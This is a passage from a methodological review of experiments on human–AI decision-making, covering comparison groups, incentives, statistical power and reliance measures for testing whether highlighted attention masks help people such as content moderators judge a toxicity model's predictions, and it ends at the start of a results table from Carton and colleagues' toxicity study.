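Choosing cases by the model's confidence can further reduce the room for improvement. Xu and colleagues found that, on their main test set, the model's confidence averaged 0.65 on cases that only the people got right and 0.52 on cases that both got wrong. An experimenter who picks the cases with the lowest confidence will therefore collect many that neither people nor the model can solve.

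The overlap also varies between tasks that look alike. Bansal and colleagues found many cases in the beer reviews that the model got right and people found hard. They found few in the book reviews, where the prediction raised accuracy by only 2.2% relative to unaided people.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) explains how overlap can make advice harmful. In this theory, the person and the AI each have some clues about the answer, and some may be the same. A person who shows "correlation neglect" treats the AI's view as entirely new evidence and so counts the shared clues twice.

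Suppose the person has 20 equally informative clues, which make them right 75% of the time, and the AI has ten, which make it right 68% of the time. Under the theory's assumptions:

- If they share no clues, a person who fully trusts the AI reaches 80%.
- If they share nine of the AI's ten clues, the person could reach 75.5% by counting each clue once.
- If the person counts the nine shared clues twice, they fall to 74.3%, which is worse than working alone.

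The AI is equally accurate throughout. If a person gives the AI's evidence full weight, this kind of harm can occur only when they already have more than half of the AI's clues.

Kong and colleagues also applied the theory to data from 315 people who answered exam questions with help from a language model. They estimated that people already had only 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of a smaller model's, and that they gave the AI's advice about a quarter of the weight they should have. In that setting, distrust did more harm than double counting. Toxicity may be different, because the person and the model both respond to the same insults. A mask could then be useful even when it doesn't help readers catch errors, because a reader who sees that the model relied on an insult they had already noticed can conclude that the prediction adds little information.

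People rarely achieve all the improvement that combining their answers with a model's could give. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on the overlap in errors under which combining answers helps, and finds that current models don't naturally meet them on a range of forecasting tasks. Researchers should also use people's unaided answers to measure the possible improvement, because advice makes people's errors more like the model's. When Shi and colleagues gave people three candidate answers from Sonnet, people's accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% without help. The gap is large, although Shi and colleagues did not treat this comparison as a test of cause and effect.

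### What each comparison group rules out

The group that sees the prediction with the mask needs something to compare it with. Each comparison group tests a different explanation for the result:

| Comparison group | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Unassisted | Whether the prediction and mask together help at all |
| Prediction only | Whether the mask adds anything to the prediction |
| Mask only | Whether highlighting improves people's own reading |
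| Prediction with placebo mask | Whether any highlighting would have had the same effect |
| Prediction with confidence | Whether one number would work as well |

All groups should see the same cases with the same predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, where people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Only the presentation of the model differed between the groups that had one, so the model's accuracy couldn't explain any difference between them.

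An unassisted group is needed to measure the room for improvement, but comparing it with the mask group gives little evidence about the mask's effect. In Lai and Tan's experiment, unaided workers scored 51.1%, no better than guessing, and the prediction alone raised accuracy to 61.9%. Without a prediction-only group, this 10.8-point gain would have looked like an effect of the highlighting.

The **mask-only** group is hard to build because a mask can reveal the prediction. Lai and Tan highlighted words without showing which answer those words supported. Workers' accuracy rose slightly, but Lai and Tan suspect that workers were mostly copying patterns from the practice reviews, such as the frequent use of "my" in a fake one. With the hard-attention toxicity model that Carton and colleagues built in 2018, a comment with no highlighting almost always has a low toxicity score, so readers could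 soon work out the prediction.

A mask without a prediction may also be a good design in its own right. In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that showing people the evidence an AI had found, but not its verdict, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference too small to count as a change. No other form of assistance in the experiment raised accuracy when the verdict was right without lowering it when the verdict was wrong.

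As a **placebo**, Lai and Tan shaded the same number of words at random. Agreement was 73.4% with random shading, significantly higher than with the prediction alone, and 78.7% with the real shading. Much of an explanation's apparent effect can come from its presence, whatever it highlights. Random words are a fairly weak placebo, however, because readers may notice that words like "the" and "of" are poor reasons for a prediction. A stricter placebo would shade plausible words chosen without the model, for instance from a list of insults. If the real shading did no better than that, the model's choice of words would have contributed nothing.

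A confidence score is the most practical alternative to a mask, since most classifiers already produce one and it takes a second to read. Bansal and colleagues used the prediction with its confidence as their baseline for this reason. They corrected the scores first, because their model's confidence didn't match how often it was right. Without this correction, a mask might appear more helpful than the confidence score only because the score was misleading. The baseline group should also see the confidence score if the mask group does.

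Few studies can recruit enough people for all of these groups. Researchers can collect the unassisted answers in a small pilot, as Bansal and colleagues did, which leaves more people for the prediction-only and placebo groups.

### Asking for a first answer

Participants can see the case, the prediction and the mask together, or they can answer alone first and then revise their answer after seeing the advice. Comparing the two answers shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether someone who agrees with the model followed it or reached the same answer independently.

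Even then, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) points out, a first answer that already matches the advice gives no information about reliance. If a person and a model are each right 80% of the time on a two-way choice, and their errors are independent, they disagree on only 32% of the cases, and the other 68% can't show whether the person would have deferred.

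Asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice may also change how they use it. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first answer, and that many real tools never ask for one. They also re-examined an image-labelling experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, in which people who answered first agreed with the AI less and ended up less accurate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that asking first may help. Their participants often failed to correct the model's inflated price for an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms, especially when they could see the model's formula. People who could see the formula did better in a later experiment that asked for their own estimates first, perhaps because they noticed the odd layout before the formula distracted them. But other differences between the two experiments may have contributed.

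Von Felten and colleagues realised during their study that repeated advice could influence people's first answers on later cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this by collecting first estimates for all twelve apartments before mentioning the model.

A mask might help people find an insult they had skipped, but they are also less likely to need that help if they are asked to read and judge the whole comment before seeing the mask. If moderators will see the mask as soon as they open a comment, the main experiment should show the comment, the model's advice and the mask together.

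### Incentives, instructions and participants

Participants who earn the same for any answer have little reason to inspect a mask. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a flat fee. Mishra and colleagues did too, and they also required participants to look at each car for at least 20 seconds. Lai and Tan paid five cents for each review, plus a 40% bonus if the answer was correct.

Bansal and colleagues designed a bonus better suited to the question. Participants earned five cents for every correct decision, plus 50 cents if they got more than 90% right or a dollar for more than 95%. Since the model was right 84% of the time, nobody could earn the extra money by always agreeing with it. These studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of payment, but a per-answer bonus combined with a very accurate model rewards people for accepting its advice without thinking.

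What participants are told about the model's reliability can matter as much as the mask. When Lai and Tan told workers that the classifier was about 87% accurate, the workers' accuracy rose from 61.9% to 74.6%, slightly more than with the highlighting. They then tested false statements and found that people agreed with the classifier more when told it was 50% accurate, which is no better than chance on a two-way choice, than when told nothing about its accuracy. Adding that it was "correct 5 out of 10 times" reduced agreement to roughly the level without any statement. Every group should therefore receive the same information about reliability, preferably as counts.

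Feedback is another way to inform people. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every review whether they had been right, so they could learn what the model's mistakes looked like. A mask might become more useful with such practice, but moderators seldom find out whether they were right, so they might not get this benefit at work.

Whether a study recruits experts or crowdworkers affects how much participants can improve and how well they can recognise a bad mask. Mishra and colleagues recruited people who had bought or assessed used cars but excluded professional dealers, who might have needed no help. They also cite research on medical images in which more detailed output helped the least experienced people most. Crowdworkers can reasonably judge whether the public would find a comment toxic, as members of the public themselves, but they are a poor substitute for radiologists when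 the masks are on chest scans. Screening helps with tasks that fall between these two extremes. Only 35% of the crowdworkers who tried the law-school reasoning questions of Bansal and colleagues passed the two screening questions.

### The risks of adding more errors

A good model makes few mistakes, so researchers often select extra cases that it got wrong. Otherwise each participant might get only one or two chances to overrule it correctly. But this also selects for cases where the label is wrong.

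Suppose a model is truly right on 90% of cases in a task with two possible answers, and 5% of the labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the model. Out of 1,000 cases, the model appears wrong on 140. Of these, 95 are real errors and 45 are right predictions with wrong labels, so almost a third of the apparent errors are false. If half of the test set consists of apparent errors, about 16% of its cases have wrong labels. The false share grows as models improve, and for a model that is truly right on 95% of cases, it would be half of the apparent errors.

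In such cases, a participant who rightly follows the prediction counts as overreliant, so a mask that helps people recognise sound predictions will seem to increase overreliance.

Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets with at least 90% accurate labels on which the model scored below 70%. This filter is sensible, but in a two-way task at exactly those limits, random label mistakes would still account for a quarter of the model's apparent errors. It is safer to check the selected cases again, as Carton and colleagues did when they relabelled the comments in their toxicity experiment. The checkers should not see the predictions, and they should also check the cases that the model apparently got right. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, three car experts set the right answers without seeing the AI's advice. Bansal and colleagues kept only unambiguous reviews, which gives clean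 labels but also removes the borderline cases on which people may most want help.

Adding errors also makes the model look worse than it would in use. People lose trust in a model after seeing it fail, which is why Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues always showed the two apartments with unusual layouts last. Putting the observed rates into the formula with the model's real accuracy corrects part of this distortion. If participants agree with 70% of right predictions and 50% of wrong ones, final accuracy is 60% in a test where the model is right half the time and 68% at a real accuracy of 90%. But after a week with the model at its real accuracy, the same people might agree with 95% of right predictions and 85% of wrong ones, which would make final accuracy 87%. No calculation can recover those rates from the test, so a second group should see the model at its normal accuracy.

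Selection can also skew the kinds of error that people see. Bansal and colleagues used equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. Von Felten and colleagues compared two versions of a tool for distinguishing colds, influenza and dengue fever, one of them trained on data with too many dengue cases. Their 46 lay participants adjusted their reliance less well with the skewed version. If nearly all the errors in a toxicity test are false positives, people can do well by distrusting every "toxic" prediction, whatever the mask shows.

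### Statistical power and null results

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of *n* people each, the smallest difference that they can detect with this power is roughly

2.8 *· s ·* √(2/*n*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of participants' accuracy scores. In the experiment of Mishra and colleagues, *s* was 11.5 percentage points and each group had 60 people, so the smallest detectable difference was about 5.9 points. A fairly informative mask might improve accuracy by only two points. Detecting that would take about 520 people per group.

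Giving each participant more cases can be less expensive than recruiting more participants. Each participant judged only 16 cars, and with so few cases, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 points. Doubling the number of cars would therefore roughly halve the number of people needed, provided they didn't get tired.

The number of different cases matters too. In the same experiment, people hardly differed in underlying ability, but the cars differed greatly in difficulty. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave everyone the same apartments to reduce noise, which makes differences between groups easier to see but means the conclusions may not apply to other apartments. Bansal and colleagues had around 100 participants per group, but all their findings about wrong predictions on the beer reviews came from the same eight reviews.

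Statistical power is lowest for wrong predictions, the cases that matter most, because participants see fewer of them than right ones. Lai and Tan collected 1,600 judgments per group, but only about 200 of them concerned wrong predictions. This may explain the odd result that workers agreed significantly more with right predictions than with wrong ones when they saw random highlighting, but not when they saw the real highlighting.

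Small experiments can also produce false successes. Schoeffer and colleagues calculated that if a model is right on 60 of 100 cases, a person who can't tell right advice from wrong and follows 95 of its predictions has a 31% chance of scoring higher than the model.

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that a mask does nothing or that the experiment was too small. A 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, helps distinguish the two. In the used-car experiment, for example, people without written explanations overruled 40% of the wrong advice, and the interval for the rate with explanations ran from roughly 32% to 44%. The explanations could therefore have lowered the rate substantially or raised it modestly. When a difference is too small for their experiment to detect, Mishra and colleagues rightly conclude that any effect is limited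 in size, not that there is none.

Bansal and colleagues obtained a much more informative null result. On the beer reviews, people were 89% accurate when they saw the model's prediction and its confidence, and 88% accurate when they also saw highlighted words. Based on the published figures, the interval for the effect of highlighting runs from a loss of about 2.5 percentage points to a gain of about half a point, which nearly rules out a useful benefit for these reviews.

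It is best to decide before the experiment which effects would be too small to matter. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, which tested whether written explanations helped two language models judge energy forecasts. The findings may not apply to people, but the method does. The researchers treated a change of up to about five percentage points as negligible, and required a 95% probability that the true effect was that small before concluding that the explanations made no practical difference. In one task, accuracy was 39.2% with the explanation and all the supporting data and 35.8% with neither. The difference was not significant, but the probability that the true effect was negligible was only 35%.

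## Choosing outcome measures that would show a benefit

A large experiment with well-chosen cases can still lead to the wrong conclusion if it measures the wrong outcome. The field has not settled on one. In the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, these were the most common measures of what people did:

| Measure | Studies using it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the final answer | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
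| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
| Agreement | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |

Twenty of the studies also asked participants for their impressions, such as how much they trusted the system. A mask that helps nobody would still score well on some of these measures.

### One hundred decisions

A person makes 100 decisions, each with two possible answers. They answer alone, see the model's prediction, and then answer again. The model is right on 60 of the cases, and the first answers turn out like this:

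| | First answer right | First answer wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Model wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| All | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The person's initial answer matches the model's in 56 cases. Both are right in 40 of these and wrong in 16. If the person never changes an answer that matches the model's, the outcome depends only on the 44 cases where the answers differ. The person should switch to the model's answer in 20 of these and keep their own in 24.

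When the person sees only the prediction, they correct 12 of the 20 wrong answers and keep 15 of the 24 right ones. With mask A, they correct 16 and keep 11. With mask B, they correct 15 and keep 19.

| Measure | Prediction only | Mask A | Mask B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.0% | 67.0% | 74.0% |
| Agreement | 77.0% | 85.0% | 76.0% |
| Agreement when the model is right | 86.7% | 93.3% | 91.7% |
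| Agreement when it is wrong (overreliance) | 62.5% | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| Relative AI reliance | 60.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Relative self-reliance | 62.5% | 45.8% | 79.2% |
| Switch fraction | 47.7% | 65.9% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 61.4% | 61.4% | 77.3% |

Only Mask B improves the person's use of the advice. It adds seven right decisions, three by correcting more errors and four by preserving more right answers, whereas Mask A adds four and loses four others.

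### Accuracy and agreement

The organisation paying for the system usually wants accuracy, and in this example accuracy identifies the right mask. But greater compliance with the advice can also raise accuracy. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that people judged 61.8% of the cars correctly with only the overall advice and 66.9% with separate verdicts and written explanations. The difference was statistically significant but came mostly from compliance, which accuracy alone would not have revealed.

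Agreement counts accepting a wrong prediction as a success, so it would rank mask A first and mask B last, below showing no mask. The switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the model's answer, has the same fault. Both are still worth recording as a check on the experiment, because a mask has little chance to affect people's decisions if they ignore nearly every prediction.

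### Splitting agreement by whether the model was right

Calculating agreement separately for right and wrong predictions removes most of the ambiguity. Overreliance is the percentage of wrong predictions that people agree with, and underreliance is the percentage of right predictions that they disagree with. In the example, underreliance is 13.3% with the prediction only, 6.7% with mask A and 8.3% with mask B.

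Neither underreliance nor overreliance is a safe measure by itself. In this example, underreliance alone would favour mask A. Mask B would do better on overreliance alone, but a design that persuaded people to ignore the model completely would do better still. Someone who ignored the model would still share its answer on the 16 cases where both were wrong from the start, so their overreliance would be 40% and their accuracy would fall back to 64%. Raees and Papangelis complain that researchers focus more on overreliance than on underreliance, and their counts of 13 and 8 support this.

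The word "overreliance" also needs checking in every paper, because researchers divide by different totals. With the prediction only, the person in the example ends with the model's wrong answer 25 times:

- As a share of the 40 wrong predictions, this is 62.5%.
- von Felten and colleagues count only people who started with the right answer and abandoned it. There are nine such decisions, or 37.5% of the 24 chances to make that mistake.
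- An appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis divides the same nine decisions by all 44 disagreements, which gives 20.5%.

All three figures describe identical behaviour, so comparing the overreliance in one experiment with the overreliance in another means little until the formulas match.

Testing right and wrong advice separately can also mislead. In the used-car experiment, written explanations significantly increased agreement with right advice (*p* = 0.007) and had no significant effect on overruling wrong advice (*p* = 0.515). The second test was much weaker because there were three times as many right predictions as wrong ones, so its result doesn't show that explanations did no harm when the advice was wrong. The test that matters is whether the effect on agreement differed between right and wrong advice, and it showed no detectable difference (*p* = 0.40). Mishra and colleagues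 warn against reading the result as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

The result of even that test depends on the scale. If we subtract agreement with wrong predictions from agreement with right ones, the difference in the example is 24.2 points with the prediction only and 20.8 with mask A, so mask A looks slightly harmful. Many statistical analyses compare odds instead. With the prediction only, the odds of agreeing are 3.9 times as high when the model is right as when it is wrong. With mask A they are 5.3 times as high, so it looks slightly helpful. Mask B does best on both scales, with a difference of 39.2 points and an odds ratio of about 10. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data and be cautious about claiming an improvement that appears on only one scale.

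### What a first answer adds

Of the 25 wrong predictions that the person ended up sharing, 16 were on cases they had already got wrong alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that these differ ethically from the other nine, in which the advice talked a competent person out of a right answer. They proposed two measures that leave out every case where the advice merely confirmed the first answer:

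*relative AI reliance* = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

*relative self-reliance* = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both be 100% for a person who used the advice perfectly. In the example, relative AI reliance rises from 12 out of 20 to 16 out of 20 with mask A, while relative self-reliance falls from 15 out of 24 to 11 out of 24. The four correct decisions gained cancel out the four lost, so accuracy alone doesn't show either change.

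Real interventions can produce this pattern. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3 and 32.9 points compared with explanations that only scored features. But they lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0 and 24.6 points compared with no explanation. Reporting only the first result would have made the explanations look successful. Intervals this wide are typical because these measures use few decisions.

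In the example, the two denominators are 20 and 24 out of 100 decisions. A participant who judged 16 cases with the same mix would contribute about three decisions to one measure and four to the other. Some participants would contribute none to a measure, leaving their score on it undefined, so researchers have to pool decisions across people or use a statistical model that allows for uneven numbers. The denominators also depend on skill. A strong participant gives few wrong first answers, probably on the hardest cases, so their relative AI reliance may look poor for reasons unrelated to the mask. Group comparisons are safest when first answers are about equally accurate across groups.

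The two rates shouldn't be averaged either. Their average rises from 61.3% with the prediction only to 62.9% with mask A, although the number of correct decisions is the same, because averaging gives both sets of disagreements equal weight regardless of size. If a single figure is needed, accuracy after initial disagreement is better. It is the share of all 44 disagreements that end with the right answer, and it doesn't change with mask A. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports this measure beside the two separate rates.

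When a task has more than two possible answers, these measures also leave out some improvements. A person and a model can give different wrong answers, and the mask may lead the person to a third answer that is right. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the final answer matches neither the person's first answer nor the model's, because they see these as collaboration rather than reliance. This is reasonable for studying reliance, but a moderator who finds the right band of toxicity that way has still made a better decision, and measuring accuracy captures that improvement.

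Twenty of the 22 reviewed studies collected a first answer in at least one experiment. Where asking for one would make the test unrealistic, researchers can still compare groups by splitting the results by whether the model was right. If participants are randomly assigned to see the mask or not, and everyone judges the same cases, decisions people would have got wrong anyway are about equally common in every group, so they largely cancel out when the groups are compared.

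### Complementary performance and the room above it

In the example, the person alone is right on 64 cases and the model alone on 60. The person is right on 67 when shown only the prediction, which is already complementary performance. They are also right on 67 with mask A, so mask A adds nothing to the prediction. If a study compared the masked group only with the person alone and the model alone, readers would wrongly attribute the improvement to mask A.

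The standard is also hard to meet. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

Definitions of complementarity also vary. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that the final decisions be better than the model's alone. By that definition, the person in the example would achieve complementarity by ignoring the model, because the person scores 64 alone and the model scores 60.

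It is more informative to measure how much of the possible gain people achieve. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a baseline and a benchmark for this. The baseline is the score from always using the person's answer or always using the model's, whichever is higher. Here it is 64. The benchmark is the score of an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks one of the two. If the clues revealed every error, the benchmark would be 84, because both answers are wrong on 16 cases. Real clues reveal less, so the true benchmark is lower and has to be estimated. With 84 as the benchmark, people could make 20 more correct decisions than the baseline. They make three more with the prediction only, three more with mask A and ten more with mask B.

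Guo and colleagues treat an explanation as a garbled version of information that the ideal decision-maker already has. In their theory, a mask therefore cannot raise the benchmark. It can help only people who fall short of the ideal, by making the information easier to notice or use.

They then divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. With mask A, the person follows the model in 29 of the 44 disagreements, though it is right in only 20. Someone who follows it 29 times can make at most 75 correct decisions, so the reliance loss is nine decisions (84 − 75) and the discrimination loss is eight (75 − 67). With mask B, the person follows it 20 times, which is the ideal number, so the whole shortfall of ten decisions is discrimination loss.

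The division helps in deciding what to fix. A person who follows the model too often may only need to know how accurate it is, whereas a person who follows it in the wrong cases needs better clues or more reason to study them. But discrimination loss alone is a poor way to judge a mask. Mask A has less of it than mask B, and someone who followed every prediction would have none, because no one can do better while following every prediction.

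Using expected scores also answers Fok's objection about the two identical loan applications. If the person and the model are equally likely to be right on a case, following the model does not lower the expected score, whatever the outcome.

### Which errors people make, and what they cost

Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally. In moderation, the false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the person flags as toxic, and the false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that they let through.

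A mask could easily shift the balance between them. Red highlighting may make any comment look worse, so people might flag more comments of both kinds. Suppose that 20 comments out of 100 are toxic:

| | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments missed | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Harmless comments flagged | 8 of 80 (10%) | 14 of 80 (17.5%) |
| Accuracy | 84% | 81% |
| Cost if a miss is five times as bad | 48 | 39 |

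Accuracy is three points lower with the mask, but the mask is still an improvement for a platform that considers a missed attack five times as bad as a wrongful flag. The two designs are equally good if a miss is twice as bad, and the platform is better off without the mask if a miss is less than twice as bad.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) treats accuracy as a special case of a decision's value, in which every right answer is worth one and every wrong answer nothing. A cost-weighted measure instead uses the actual value of each kind of right and wrong answer. Researchers need to set these values before they see the results, because almost any mask that changes the balance of errors will look good under some set of values. Participants also need to know the values, ideally through their pay, or the experiment will score them on a goal they weren't given.

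False positive and false negative rates don't reflect how common toxic comments are. In a test set of 1,000 comments where half are toxic, a person who catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones will flag 450, and 89% of those flags will be right. In a real queue where 5% of comments are toxic, the same person will flag 135 out of 1,000, and only 30% of those flags will be right. In a medical example from Von Felten and colleagues, with the same two rates and a disease that affects 1% of those screened, only about 7% of positive mammograms indicate cancer.

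Overreliance is also worth measuring separately for false alarms and missed attacks. A hard-attention mask may expose only the former, so an average over both would understate its benefit on false alarms.

### Time

Studies of reliance tend to neglect how long each decision takes. Raees and Papangelis's table of measures does not include time, even though one of the studies they cover is about trading accuracy against time. A moderator who takes 32 seconds per comment instead of 40 reviews 25% more comments in an hour, which might well matter more to a platform than two points of accuracy.

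Time is simple to measure, but easy to measure badly. A few participants will leave the screen partway through, so the median is a better summary than the mean. Timing should start when the comment appears, so that it includes the time people spend looking at the mask. A compulsory minimum viewing time, such as the 20 seconds in the used-car experiment, discourages careless clicking but hides any time savings below the minimum.

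Faster decisions can mean that the mask helped people find the relevant words sooner, or that they stopped reading and accepted the prediction. The overreliance rate, which is how often people agree with wrong predictions, helps to distinguish the two. If people decide faster and this rate doesn't rise, the time saving is probably real. If it does rise, they saved some of that time by checking less.

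### Stated trust

Trust ratings are easy to collect and bear some relation to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. But the ratings predict agreement with the advice, and agreement is the measure by which mask A would be chosen.

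People are also poor judges of whether highlighting has helped them. In an experiment that its researchers described on AIhub, most participants who saw highlights believed the highlighted information was useful, yet they made significantly worse decisions. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations were misleading as when they revealed the bias.

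Ratings can still tell a designer whether people would put up with a mask or switch it off.

### Predicting the model is a different task from deciding well

Many researchers test explanations by asking people to predict what the model will say. They assume that people who can do this understand the model, and that understanding it should help them use it. Buçinca and colleagues tested this assumption in 2020 by comparing this prediction task with one in which people used the model's advice. Both tasks asked about the same meals and used the same two kinds of explanation.

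In the prediction task, 183 people saw photographs of 24 meals and predicted whether a simulated AI would say that fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. They also saw the correct answer for each meal. Each person saw similar meals as the explanation for half of the photographs and lists of recognised ingredients for the other half. In the decision task, 102 other people answered the question about fat themselves. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw only the AI's answer, and 65 saw its answer with explanations.

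| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Correct when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| **Deciding about the meal** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

Performance did not differ between the explanations on the prediction task, but on the decision task it differed by 15 points in the cases where people needed to overrule the system. Preferences also reversed, with 62% preferring the similar meals after predicting the AI's output and 63% preferring the ingredient lists after making decisions.

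Buçinca and colleagues think that effort explains the reversal. Participants had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they could decide about a meal while barely looking at the explanation. Those in the prediction task rated the ingredient lists as more demanding than the similar meals, and people making decisions may have skipped that effort and accepted the AI's answer. In a small follow-up consistent with this account, 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, which forces attention onto the explanation. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction task had. Asking participants to think aloud may therefore make them more careful than real users would be.

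The same study found that explanations raised overall accuracy on the decision task from 68% to 74%. The evidence for this gain is weaker than the published test suggests, because the test treated 2,016 answers as independent although they came from only 84 people, 19 of whom had seen no explanation. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and found the same main effects.

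In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the prediction task to test how faithful an explanation has to be. They showed 200 people jagged line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A peak or a valley in one short stretch of the line decided the class, but it was hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heat map marked the stretch that supposedly mattered. For one group it covered the right place, and for the others it was shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area was in the right place. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer on 20 more without feedback, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

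| Highlighting in the right place | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Performance was clearly worse with highlighting at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Performance at 70% was already so low that it had little room to fall further at 55%. Individual results varied widely even with perfect highlighting, as some people predicted very well and others stayed close to guessing. With highlighting at 70% or 55%, nobody got more than three quarters right.

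Understanding was hard to measure even here. Only 14 of the 51 people with perfect highlighting could describe the pattern the AI used, and some who predicted well described the wrong one. People's ratings of the explanations tracked their performance only when the highlighting was perfect, so the ratings could not be used to detect misleading highlighting.

This is good evidence that badly misplaced highlighting stops people from learning what a model does. It can't show whether better highlighting helps them catch errors, because the simulated AI gave the true class for every graph. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that success at prediction need not carry over to joint decisions, but they call it a minimal requirement and consider explanations that fail it unlikely to improve decisions. That seems right for unfamiliar data such as their graphs, where people have nothing else to rely on.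 It is less convincing for comments, where a mask could help readers without teaching them anything about the model.

Guessing a model's prediction should also be tested separately from judging whether it is right, because people taking advice can already see the prediction. They need to know whether to trust it. Someone who learns that a detector flags every comment containing "idiot" might correctly predict that it will flag a particular comment, without being any better at judging whether readers would find that comment toxic.

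The prediction task can still help explain a null result. If a mask makes no difference to decisions, a small extra group of participants can use it to try to predict what the model will do. Failure would suggest that the mask conveys little about the model, whereas success would suggest that people learned something from it but could not use what they learned or did not bother to.

### A recommended set

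For most experiments on attention masks, the primary measure should be the difference in final accuracy between people who see the prediction with the mask and people who see the prediction alone. If one kind of error is much worse than the other, the primary measure should instead be a score that weights errors by their severity. A gain is easy to interpret when the task has two possible answers and the model is right half the time. With a more accurate model, results should also be reported separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

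Accuracy can be split into agreement with right predictions and agreement with wrong predictions, each reported with a confidence interval for both groups. If accuracy rises because people reject more wrong predictions, or accept more right ones without accepting more wrong ones, the mask has improved their use of advice. If both rates rise by similar amounts, people have mostly become more compliant, and the gain will last only as long as the model stays accurate. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance measure the same thing in more detail, but they require people to answer before seeing advice, so they belong in a separate study unless the system's eventual users would also do that.

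The third measure is median time per decision, tested as a separate benefit. A mask that saves time without changing accuracy is worth having, provided that agreement with wrong predictions rises by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Ruling out a larger rise requires an experiment with many wrong predictions.

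## The toxicity experiment of Carton, Mei and Resnick

In August 2018, Carton and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to answering the question directly. They used a model that was wrong more often than right, paid people for correct answers, and compared people who saw only its prediction with people who also saw a mask. The masks had no measurable effect on accuracy, but they made people faster and seem to have changed which mistakes people made.

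### The design

The comments came from a collection of roughly 100,000, each labelled by at least ten crowdworkers. On a random sample, the model would have put 86% of comments in the correct toxicity band out of four, and would have correctly classified 96% as toxic or nontoxic. Carton and colleagues chose four bands to make the task harder for people and leave more room for improvement.

They selected 96 comments and divided them into two sets of 48, each with 12 comments from each band. The model had put six of each 12 in the right band and the other six in wrong bands, spread over the other three as evenly as the collection allowed. By the original labels, half the comments were toxic and the model was right half the time.

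In the first phase of the experiment, 108 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, gave their own opinions on whether comments were toxic, with 54 workers assigned to each set. The share who called a comment toxic determined its correct band. In the second phase, 480 other workers from the same marketplace each saw one set and guessed the band for every comment. They earned $1.25 plus five cents for each correct guess.

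The 480 formed six groups of 80. One worked unassisted, one saw only the full mask, and one saw only the prediction. The other three saw the prediction with one of these masks:

- The **full** mask came from the hard-attention model described earlier, which tries to highlight everything toxic.
- The **partial** mask kept only the single highlighted passage that best supported an accurate prediction by itself.
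- The **keyword** mask came from a separate word-counting classifier. It highlighted the same words in every comment regardless of context, so it could conflict with the prediction beside it.

### The results

| Group | Accuracy | Agreement | False negatives | False positives | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
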